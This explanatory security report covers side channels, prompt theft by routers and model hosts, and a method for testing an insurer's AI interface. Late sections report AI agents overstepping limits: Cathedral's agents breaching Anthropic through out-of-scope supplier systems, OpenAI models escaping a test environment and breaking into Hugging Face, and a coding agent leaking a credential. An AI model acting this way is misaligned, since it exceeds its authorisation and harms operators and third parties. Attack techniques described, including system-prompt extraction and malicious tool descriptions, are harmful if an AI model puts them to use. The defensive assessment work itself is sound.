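Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic between the agents and the model 85 to 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best result given in the abstract is 90.7%. With traffic from only one agent, the classifier was right 66.5 to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

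For ordinary chat, Pouryousef and colleagues could sort prompts into six categories with 67% accuracy from the replies alone, compared with 17% for guessing. This suggests agents' traffic is more distinctive than chat traffic, although the two experiments used different models and tasks. The most useful clue was the amount of data agents sent to the model in each burst. Even without size information, the classifier identified the task 54 to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide the task.

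The conditions favoured the attacker because every agent used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier chose from a fixed list of tasks. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a team coordinated its work in a way the classifier hadn't been trained on. However, the researchers withheld network addresses, which a real observer can often see. An address can be revealing even without traffic measurements, such as when an agent contacts a hospital's tool server.

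Traffic can also identify the agent. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), scored 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers using such methods to find unapproved agents inside companies, but notes that they need a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that they give only a probable answer.

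### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Effect on the leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Ends cache hits between customers, if routers preserve the separation | 2.29 to 3.14 times the input cost in one model of agent traffic; 1.7 to 2.5% extra if public openings stay shared |
| Delaying only cache hits | Little, because requests behind the hit still finish early | Customers lose the faster reply |
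| Random delay on every reply | Cuts the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server | An average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply |
| Random filler in each packet | Whisper Leak score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini, and much further for most other models tested | Text appears in chunks |
| Adding fake packets | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o mini | Two to three times the traffic |

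The cache percentages and the Whisper Leak scores measure different things, so the six defences in the table can't all be ranked together. For caching, separation is clearly better than delay. For streaming, filler and batching both add little overhead, and a provider can combine them. Padding every packet to one size and sending packets at a constant rate would protect users better, but would use much more bandwidth and slow replies down.

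More simply, the insurer could send short answers whole instead of streaming them. An observer could still see the total length and the time taken, but not the sequence that Whisper Leak analyses. A policyholder would hardly notice the wait for one sentence, though streaming is more useful for long answers.

### How much these attacks matter

For most operators, an open server or a leaked key is far more urgent than a cache attack or traffic analysis. A stranger can use an open server with one ordinary request, and a thief can use a leaked key until somebody revokes it. Either may give the attacker actual records or free computing. A cache attack requires a shared cache and a text the attacker already has, and it usually reveals only that someone sent that text recently. Traffic analysis requires a position on the network and a classifier trained for the right model, and it reveals a probable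 topic.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside research. This is weak reassurance, because an observer who only records traffic leaves nothing for the victim to find.

The order may be different for a user whose government monitors the network. A state agency with access to an internet provider can already record traffic, and it can train one classifier to use on millions of people. Even a false alarm could lead to an interrogation. The user can't add padding to the AI provider's replies, and a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel, may not be enough. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* notes that VPN traffic often keeps recognisable patterns.

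An operator can check for shared caches cheaply once its servers and keys are secure. The largest tests by Gu and colleagues cost about $2 to $8 each on the chat services they audited. If the API reports cached tokens, two test accounts and four requests may be enough to find a shared cache, though a test that finds none needs repeating because requests may reach different servers.

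## Routers and hosts that can read prompts

TLS protects each connection separately, so the router, any reseller the router uses and the company that runs the model can all read a prompt. An observer on the network has to infer the conversation's topic from packet sizes.

### One prompt through four companies

Suppose the insurer's router passes a policyholder's question to the cheapest seller on a marketplace, and the seller forwards it to a model host.

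| Connection | Credential | Whom the receiver can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder to insurer | Login session | The policyholder |
| Insurer to router | The insurer's API key | The insurer |
| Router to reseller | The router's API key | The router |
| Reseller to model host | The reseller's API key | The reseller |

Each sender also checks the receiver's TLS certificate, so the insurer can be sure it has reached the router. The insurer has no such assurance about the reseller or the host, and may never learn their names. The host's login records show only the reseller, but the prompt contains the claim record and the policyholder's name.

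OpenRouter's customers can ask for zero data retention, which limits OpenRouter to hosts that have promised not to keep prompts and replies after processing a request. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the setting binds only the company that receives the request from OpenRouter, and that company may rely on others to process it.

People who have never heard of routers can also have their prompts exposed. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a breach at Fireworks AI, a model host, that exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking program. Those users had chosen Notion, and many probably didn't know that Fireworks AI was involved.

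### Nearly two million marked prompts

From July to November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts sent along such routes. They sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained canaries, which are planted secrets whose only purpose is to reveal their reader when used. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and disregard for zero data retention settings.

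The planted secrets included Amazon cloud keys for empty accounts, passwords for remote login, unique web links and references to private code repositories. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each secret appeared in one prompt to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it.

Suppose the researchers send one key to host A through router B on 3 October, and send it nowhere else. If somebody tries the key two days later, the researchers can look up the request that carried it, including its route and privacy setting. The key is too long to guess, so somebody must have copied it from that prompt, unless it leaked from the researchers' own records.

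A single use of a key narrows the search to the companies on one route. Comparing routes can narrow it further. If keys sent to host A through several unrelated routers are all used, the host is the most likely source of the leak.

### Intruders at three hosts

The researchers found attackers stealing data from three model hosts. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. Because the hosts processed the bait alongside real customers' requests, Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Nobody has published a count of those requests.

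In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that the host had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attackers must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. A promise not to store prompts would not have protected these requests, even if the host kept it, because the host still had to receive them. At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried the zero data retention setting.

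The thieves tested some keys within hours. They listed storage folders, searched for more secrets and tried to create new users so they could get back in later. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the hosts, because secrets from both turned up on the same rented server.

### Resellers and a lab that followed links

Other leaks involved no break-in. Sellers on an AI marketplace that Dragos doesn't name offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and kept what customers sent. One seller, apparently a person on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same computer then tested several of the planted Amazon keys.

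One of those keys had gone through a different router, whose operator was forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 paths and found several hundred systems they couldn't identify.

The researchers also found that a Chinese AI lab had fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The lab even visited links from roughly two-thirds of the requests whose privacy settings ruled out collecting or keeping the data. The researchers saw the same visits when they used the lab's models through US hosts, which suggests that those prompts also reached the lab.

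A fetched link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a stolen key. Security software often opens links automatically to check for malware, so a fetch doesn't mean a person saw the prompt. But the timing of the visits can show whether somebody stored the link. One large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint.

In another case, somebody posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after it appeared in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt, because Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters. A log containing only web addresses would also have given them the full link.

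### How the companies responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints. The researchers had flagged some of the providers behind these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It notified potentially affected customers and said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Endpoints must pass new checks to regain the status. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method for regular use and looking for hosts that forward requests to third parties.

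By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. They may not be the three that had intruders, because OpenRouter based the removals on its own investigations.

Dragos's article didn't name the Chinese lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which Dragos said MiniMax had exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. OpenRouter had already warned customers by email that a third party might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that test links in those prompts were opened 40 to 130 hours later.

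MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them. It has deleted the links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

This explanation fits the delayed visits, but it also means that links from some requests marked zero data retention were stored. A private link can be as sensitive as a password if anyone who has it can open the document. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious and advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

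### What canaries miss

A canary raises an alarm only if its reader uses it. Let q be the chance that somebody copies and tries any one planted secret, and n the number of secrets. If the chances are independent:

`P(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − q)^n`

Canaries are fake links and keys planted in prompts that trigger an alarm when someone tries them. If each canary has an independent 1% chance of being tried, 200 canaries give an 87% chance of an alarm, but 20 give only 18%. Canaries can't detect a reader who never tries them. A competitor who wants an insurer's claim records, for example, has no reason to log in to a cloud account. A host could also store every prompt, or train a model on them, without using a link or a key.

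A test that sets off no alarms therefore doesn't show that a host keeps its retention promise. The method also doesn't measure how much real data a thief has taken. It works best against thieves looking for passwords and keys, who are among the most likely to cause immediate damage.

### What 20 relays did to requests and replies

Routers can alter messages as well as read them. Wu and colleagues looked for such changes at 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent the same requests to the relays and to the official APIs, then repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

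Researchers screened 3,332 replies to requests about code and software setup for harmful packages, commands and web addresses, and confirmed no cases of injected content. This is reassuring for ordinary coding questions, but the requests were harmless, stood alone and always came from the same fixed set. A dishonest relay might wait for a long conversation or a valuable credential before tampering with replies. The researchers cite an earlier study of routers for AI agents that did find malicious edits.

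The number of relays matters more here than the number of replies. Even if the sample of 20 relays had been random and none had injected content, up to about 14% of all relays could still be doing so, at the 95% confidence level. The sample wasn't random, since the researchers chose relays that accepted ordinary payment methods and had English websites.

Other checks did find problems:

- Four relays returned tool calls in the first round although the request had disabled tools. None did so in the second round.
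- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. At one of them, the researchers could confirm that customers paid for the extra tokens.
- At seven of the ten relays with discounted prices, answers to factual questions differed from the official model's. The same was true of two of the ten other relays.

The difference between the price groups has a p-value of 0.07, so it's only weak evidence that cheap relays are worse. Different answers don't prove that a relay swapped the model, because changed settings or stored replies can also alter the answers. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model, seven had gained or lost a flag, so a relay that passes once may fail two weeks later.

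Extra tokens may mean that a relay added hidden text to the prompt or only that it changed the token count. Dragos found one marketplace seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The unwanted tool calls are easier to guard against, because the insurer's application server can refuse any tool call that the original request didn't allow.

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the relays kept conversations.

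### Stored conversations

An intruder who copies live traffic gets only what passes through during the break-in. If prompts are stored, the intruder can also read earlier conversations, and may need no skill to find them.

In October, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models, had left a database open on the internet. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives a slightly lower count, 17.6 million, and says the files included private chats and business documents. Neither number measures how many people were affected, since one customer may have stored thousands of files. Encrypting every connection to 302.ai would not have stopped a stranger from opening the database directly.

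Even a small collection of prompts can be valuable. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI notified customers that prompts from June and July had leaked. For software testing, the company had saved samples of requests to three models in a private repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent published a credential for that repository. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples.

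Together AI says it was authorized to collect the samples. The customers' prompts still reached a stranger because the company had copied them for a purpose unrelated to answering them. A customer's questions about retention should therefore also cover test data, security logs and backups.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it can establish | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
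| Contract | What each company has agreed to do | Each company's conduct, and any company outside the contract |
| Retention promise | That a host has agreed not to keep prompts | The host's logs and test systems, and its defences against intruders |
| Canary test | That somebody copied and used a planted secret | That a reader who stayed silent did no harm |
| Removing data before sending | That companies further along never received it | The filter, and whatever text remains |
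| Hardware-isolated inference | Which software is running, and that the host's staff can't read its memory | The hardware, the software inside it and every earlier stop on the route |

A contract usually lets the customer hold only the next company in the chain responsible. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) is between OpenRouter and its customer. OpenRouter states in a privacy-policy clause, reproduced by ConductAtlas, that it does not control and is not responsible for how models handle customers' inputs. ConductAtlas says this raises the question of whether OpenRouter has adequate agreements with the hosts, which European data-protection law may require. The insurer would need to ask for those agreements, or at least a list of the hosts.

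Retention settings are worth using, but customers can easily choose the wrong one. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes hosts that train on prompts, but not hosts that only store them. To exclude those too, the customer has to set `provider.zdr` to true or change `provider.data_collection` from "allow" to "deny". These settings don't cover OpenRouter's own activity logs, which OpenRouter doesn't delete on request. Dragos also recommends choosing hosts by name, checking that a privacy setting changes the route, and avoiding reseller marketplaces.

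Removing sensitive data is the only protection in the table that works against every company on the route. The insurer could replace the policyholder's name and claim number with placeholders, then restore them in the reply. But a filter can miss a name in a scanned letter, and the details of an unusual accident may identify somebody even without a name. Some questions, such as whether a policy covers a particular illness, can't be answered without the sensitive data.

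Hardware-isolated inference runs the model in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the processor shields from the host's staff and other software. The hardware signs a description of the enclave's software, which the customer can check before sending a prompt, a process called attestation. This protection is much stronger than a promise, but a router that decrypts the prompt on the way can still read it. Wu and colleagues describe AEGIS, a design that puts the forwarding software in an enclave too.

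Attestation shows which software is running, not whether that software is safe. On 8 November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a widely used inference server, to run code on one of NEAR AI's machines, inside the enclave that kept out the host's staff. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

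Sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model removes the intermediaries, but that company can still read the prompts. Running a model on one's own machine removes the outside host too. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks running models locally makes sense for most teams only for the most sensitive work. The insurer already has an inference server, so it could handle questions about claims there and send only general questions to the router. But after a storm, policyholders would wait longer for answers about their own claims.

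## How to assess an AI interface

An operator has to know which of these weaknesses its system has before deciding what to fix first. It can find out in eleven steps, each of which should leave evidence that someone else can check later.

| Step | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtain permission and set limits | A signed document naming the systems, dates, methods and contacts |
| 2. List every interface | An inventory with an owner for each endpoint |
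| 3. Map data and rights | A table of what each caller should be able to do |
| 4. Test as a stranger | Every request and reply, with its time and source address |
| 5. Test as two ordinary users | Pairs of requests for the same record, one from each account |
| 6. Test login and token handling | A recorded login, and the altered versions the server accepted or rejected |
| 7. Examine replies and side channels | Prompts, replies, response times, the model version and the number of attempts |
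| 8. Check intermediaries | Contracts, privacy settings and a list of the companies on each route |
| 9. Confirm findings by hand | Written steps that a second person has repeated |
| 10. Fix | The change, its date and who made it |
| 11. Retest | The original request and its new result |

### Permission and limits

Testing a computer system without permission can be a crime, even if the tester means no harm. The insurer can authorise tests of its own servers, but it can't give permission on behalf of the router company or its software suppliers. The insurer's permission document should list the systems that testers may access, ban requests that would change or stop a live service, and name somebody they can phone at any hour.

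Outside researchers usually rely on a company's published rules. Anthropic runs a bug-bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, and its rules of May 2026 are a useful model. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. They may not attack other people's accounts or keep any data they find, and they must report data they see by accident. They must also put their researcher name in a header on each request. If the insurer copied that rule, its staff could tell test traffic from a real attack happening at the same time.

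In return, companies often promise a safe harbor. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* describes this as a statement that the organisation authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. The promise binds only the organisation that makes it, so the router company could still sue a researcher who had the insurer's permission.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the country's main computer-crime law. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, has since written a similar framework for research on AI systems. Neither removes all legal risk. The department's policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

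AI research needs its own terms because ordinary bug bounty rules often don't cover model behaviour. Anthropic's programme, for instance, excludes jailbreaks and harmful replies, which researchers report to a separate address. The insurer should therefore state whether its testers may use prompts to try to make the assistant ignore its instructions.

### The inventory and the expected results

The insurer can start its inventory with network settings, cloud accounts and code repositories. Invoices help too, because a payment to an AI company may reveal an unregistered service. OWASP, the software-security foundation, warns about "shadow" MCP servers, which developers set up for experiments outside normal oversight, often with default credentials. An official list won't include these, so testers should also scan the insurer's own network addresses.

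For each endpoint, the insurer then records which data it can return, which credential it uses and who should be able to call it. Testers need this record before they send requests. Otherwise, they may assume that any response they get is intended.

The insurer also creates two test customers, A and B, with invented claims, so that testers can read their full files without seeing a real person's records. Each file should contain an odd phrase that appears nowhere else. If A's phrase turns up in a summary written for B, the testers will know it came from A's file.

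### Testing as a stranger and as two customers

Testers first send requests without credentials from outside the insurer's network. Santander Pelaez recommends requesting the lists of models at /v1/models and /api/tags. Testers should also send MCP's opening message to every address that might host a tool server. Attackers already do this. In 14 days, 49 addresses sent valid MCP opening messages to the small web host that Santander Pelaez studied, even though it ran no AI software.

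An endpoint that fetches a web address supplied by the caller needs a separate test for server-side request forgery. Testers can give it the address of a server they control and see whether a request arrives. If one does, the endpoint will fetch an address supplied by an outsider, and testers have shown this without touching any cloud credentials. To learn whether the endpoint also reaches private addresses, they can put a harmless page on the internal network and ask the endpoint to fetch it.

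The testers then log in as customer A, record every request the browser makes, and repeat each one as customer B. They need two accounts because with only one, they could check that a customer can open their own claim, but not whether another customer can open it too.

The results below are invented. In each cell, the expected result comes first and the observed result second. Claim 70001 belongs to customer A.

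| Request | Stranger | Customer A | Customer B | Application server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a general question in the chat | Allow / allowed | Allow / allowed | Allow / allowed | – |
| Open claim 70001 | Refuse / refused | Allow / allowed | Refuse / refused | – |
| Download the letters in claim 70001 | Refuse / refused | Allow / allowed | Refuse / **allowed** | – |
| Look up claim 70001 at the tool server | Refuse / refused | Refuse / refused | Refuse / refused | Allow only with A's token / as expected |
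| Send a prompt to the inference server | Refuse / refused | Refuse / refused | Refuse / refused | Allow / allowed |
| Read the inference server's management status | Refuse / **allowed** | Refuse / **allowed** | Refuse / **allowed** | Refuse / **allowed** |

Customer B couldn't open the claim page, so a tester who tried only that page would have recorded a pass. The letters come from a second endpoint that developers added later, and it checks only that the caller has logged in.

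The inference server in this example runs vLLM, whose API key doesn't protect the management endpoints. On the live server, the testers only read a status message. They were able to pause a copy of the server with the same settings and replace its model's weights, both without a key.

### Logins, replies and intermediaries

Testers record a normal login and then alter one element at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did with redirect addresses and PKCE challenges. They should also check that a token stops working when it expires, that the tool server rejects a token issued for a different service, and that a copied session cookie doesn't work after the customer logs out.

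Next, the testers examine the assistant's replies. They ask for the system prompt and the list of tools, and request a claim that doesn't exist to see what the error message reveals. They repeat each prompt because a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. They can also check for a shared cache by sending the same long random text from both test accounts.

Testers should use the finished application, because tests of the model alone can mislead. In their study of malicious tool descriptions, Huang and colleagues tried the same attacks on seven applications, six of which used the same model, and got different outcomes. Two of the applications asked the user to approve each tool call but showed long values in full only if the user scrolled sideways, so stolen data could be out of view when the user clicked "Approve". Where an assistant relies on human approval, testers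 should check what the user can see before clicking.

Intermediaries are harder to test because the insurer can't inspect their machines. It can ask the router company for its list of model hosts and its data retention terms, then plant canaries, such as an invented policyholder, in test prompts. In this example, the contract requires the router to delete each prompt after processing. Four weeks after sending a prompt about the invented policyholder, the testers found its full text in the request log on the insurer's account page at the router.

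### Confirming and ranking the findings

Anthropic requires researchers to supply a working demonstration with a bounty report, and it may close a report from a scanner or an AI system if the finding is false or purely theoretical. An internal team can apply the same rule by having a second person repeat each finding from written steps. Even a simple automated result can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues had two researchers review 100 servers that their software had identified as MCP servers, and one was not.

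A demonstration should stop as soon as it proves the flaw exists. Customer B's download of one invented letter is enough to prove that the check is missing. Downloading thousands of real letters would show how many letters are exposed, but the insurer can get that number by counting its claims.

The insurer then ranks the findings by who can exploit them, what an attacker can reach, how many people are affected and how easily the insurer could detect misuse. The numbers here are invented too.

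| Rank and finding | Who can exploit it | What they can reach | People affected | Detecting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open management endpoint | Anyone on the internet | The running model, which they can pause or replace | Everyone who uses the assistant | Easy for a pause, hard for a subtly altered model |
| 2. Letters visible to other customers | Any of 400,000 policyholders | Medical and financial letters | 120,000 claimants | Possible, because the logs show which account downloaded each letter |
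| 3. Router that retains prompts | The router's staff, or an intruder there | Claim records sent during the last storm | 5,000 policyholders | Almost impossible for the insurer |

The management endpoint comes first because an attacker needs no account and can change what every user receives. Another insurer could reasonably put the letters first, because it can restore a model from a backup but can't undo a stranger's reading of a medical letter. The router comes last because the fewest people can reach the data, although the insurer would probably never find out if someone did.

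The insurer doesn't have to fix the problems in ranked order. It could block the management endpoints and stop sending claims to the router on the same afternoon, while developers correct the code for the letters.

### Where a CVSS score fits badly

Software suppliers usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how hard a flaw is to exploit with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw that affects only the system containing it is:

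`impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]`

`exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI`

`score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place`

C, I and A represent damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is worth 0.56 if the damage is high and 0 if there is none. The other four values represent the attacker's network position, the difficulty of the attack, the account the attacker needs and whether another person has to take part. The score can't exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. Version 4.0, published in 2023, uses a lookup table instead of this formula.

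If the open management endpoint lets an attacker alter and stop the model but not read any data, its impact is 6.42 × 0.806 = 5.18. An easy attack over the internet that needs no account or help from a user has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total of 9.07 rounds up to 9.1, the same score as Bleeding Llama, which exposed private data.

The exposure of the letters scores 6.5 because it harms only confidentiality and the attacker needs an ordinary account. The score would be the same whether customer B could read one other claimant's letters or those of all 120,000, because the formula doesn't include the number of people affected.

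The router has kept the records of 5,000 people, but it has no score because its software did what the company configured it to do, so there is no flaw to rate.

CVSS also assumes that an attack works more or less reliably once the attacker has met its conditions. A prompt injection may work in three attempts out of 100, and the rate may change when the developer updates the model. CVSS can rate an attack's difficulty only as "low" or "high", and neither describes such an unreliable attack well. The damage also depends on the tools and permissions that each operator gives the model. Operators can adjust a score for their own systems, which helps with this, but few published scores include such an adjustment.

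Huang and colleagues scored 57 threats to MCP systems using DREAD, an older method that gives up to ten points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Malicious tool descriptions scored 46.5 out of 50. DREAD counts affected users and reproducibility, so it suits AI systems better in those respects. But the points depend on the assessor's judgement, and two assessors could easily differ by more than the half point in that score. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can find a flaw, not how easily the owner can notice its misuse.

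The insurer can keep using CVSS for flaws in software it buys, because its suppliers use the same scale. It can rank its own findings with the four questions.

### What the OWASP and NIST guides tell a tester to check

OWASP publishes several lists of common risks for different parts of a system. The 2023 API Security Top 10 begins with object-level authorization and also covers functions that only administrators should reach. Testers following it would have checked the insurer's letters and its management endpoint.

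The *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) replaced the 2025 list for language models in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the first three risks as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power than its task needs). Another category, hidden context exposure, would cover a leaked system prompt. The 2026 list is the first edition to weigh experts' rankings against a large set of real incidents, according to a contributor quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026).

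The numbering changes between editions. Huang and colleagues, following an older list, refer to excessive agency as LLM08, but it's now third. A tester who labels a finding with one of these numbers should also record the edition.

OWASP still describes its MCP list as a beta, and Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10* gives the version as 0.1. A separate guide for people who build tool servers came out in February 2026. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises its main requirements as OAuth 2.1, separate sessions for each user and a ban on passing a caller's token to another service. A tester can check each requirement by sending a request that the server should refuse. For agents, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* lists the main areas of risk as tools, identities, supply chains and memory.

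| Guide | Edition | What it tells a tester to check |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP API Security Top 10 | 2023 | Whether callers can reach other people's records or administrators' functions, and whether the inventory is complete |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Whether text can redirect the model, what its replies disclose and whether it has more power than it needs |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 | Which tools and identities an agent can use, where its components come from and what enters its memory |
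| OWASP MCP Top 10 | Beta, version 0.1 | Missing authentication, tokens in logs, permissions that grow over time, altered tools, poor logs and unapproved servers |
| NIST's API protection guidelines | 2025 | Whether each request passes checks on encryption, the calling software and then the user |

The OWASP lists describe what tends to go wrong, while NIST sets out the controls that every request should pass. NIST's controls are easier to turn into tests with clear results. For example, a tester can send a claims lookup that carries the application server's valid identity but no user identity, and the tool server should refuse it. However, a request can pass every NIST check and still contain a hostile instruction from a garage's invoice, so the insurer also needs OWASP's language-model list.

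None of these guides is a complete test plan. The prompts the router retained come closest to the OWASP categories for supply chains and disclosure, but testers wouldn't find them by sending requests to the insurer's own endpoints.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

AI agents can now carry out much of this testing. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems while working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme.

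Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies and reached parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the information that Cathedral reported reaching. Anthropic confirmed that the systems contained business contacts and some basic user account records. It said that the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, and Cathedral's list doesn't include any of these.

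Cathedral said the break-in took under 12 hours. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*, reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic said it took "several days". Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the later attempt through suppliers' software.

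Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious Cathedral's findings are. Cathedral's draft report called them a wake-up call for every American company, and Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated what they meant for national security. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

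The four questions used for the insurer help separate the two positions. The agents' access was serious for Anthropic's staff and business partners, but far less serious than a theft of model weights would have been. Anthropic told Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It is unclear from this how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes.

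Graham called the approach "out of scope" because it relied on flaws in several other companies' products. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) supports this, since it excludes systems run by third parties even if they use an Anthropic web address. The bounty rules don't repeat the exclusion, and they mention a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix, but bounty programmes usually list the systems in scope separately. A researcher could misread the boundary in good faith, but the policy makes Anthropic's reading the stronger one.

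Anthropic also accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the activity logs. Even if Cathedral broke the rules, the weaknesses it found were real, and Anthropic acted on them.

A week after the report, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would test its defences alongside its own staff. Such an arrangement can settle in advance which suppliers' systems are in scope and who keeps the logs. The insurer should make a similar arrangement and get its suppliers' consent before anyone tests their software.

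An agent also needs limits that it can't ignore or misunderstand. The Record describes evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the internet through a path left open by mistake and mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In another evaluation, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. The insurer can restrict an agent's network access to the addresses in the permission document and give it credentials only for test accounts. The insurer should also record every request in a log the agent can't edit, because the agent's summary may leave something out.

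### Fixing, retesting and clean scans

The insurer closes the management endpoints by putting the inference server behind a proxy that forwards only prompts. Developers add the owner's ID to the database query for letters, as they would for any other missing object-level check. Staff then search the download logs for accounts that fetched letters from other people's claims, since a customer may have found the flaw before the testers. The insurer can ask the router company to delete the prompts and confirm this in writing, but it can't check that no copy remains.

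In the retest, customer B requests the same letter and should be refused. Testers also check that customer A can still download it, because a change that locks everyone out would refuse customer B too. They then try related endpoints, such as those for photos and invoices, which the same developers may have written in the same way.

An automated scanner can return a clean result for an interface that leaks data. It has no record of who owns claim 70001, so it can't distinguish a correct download from a leak unless somebody supplies two accounts and the expected results. It may also fail to get far enough to test anything, as Zhou and colleagues did with about half of the servers they selected. The insurer's report should therefore list "not tested" separately from "passed".

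A model's response to the same attack can vary by chance. Suppose testers try 100 times to make the assistant reveal another customer's claim, and it refuses every time. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who also tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

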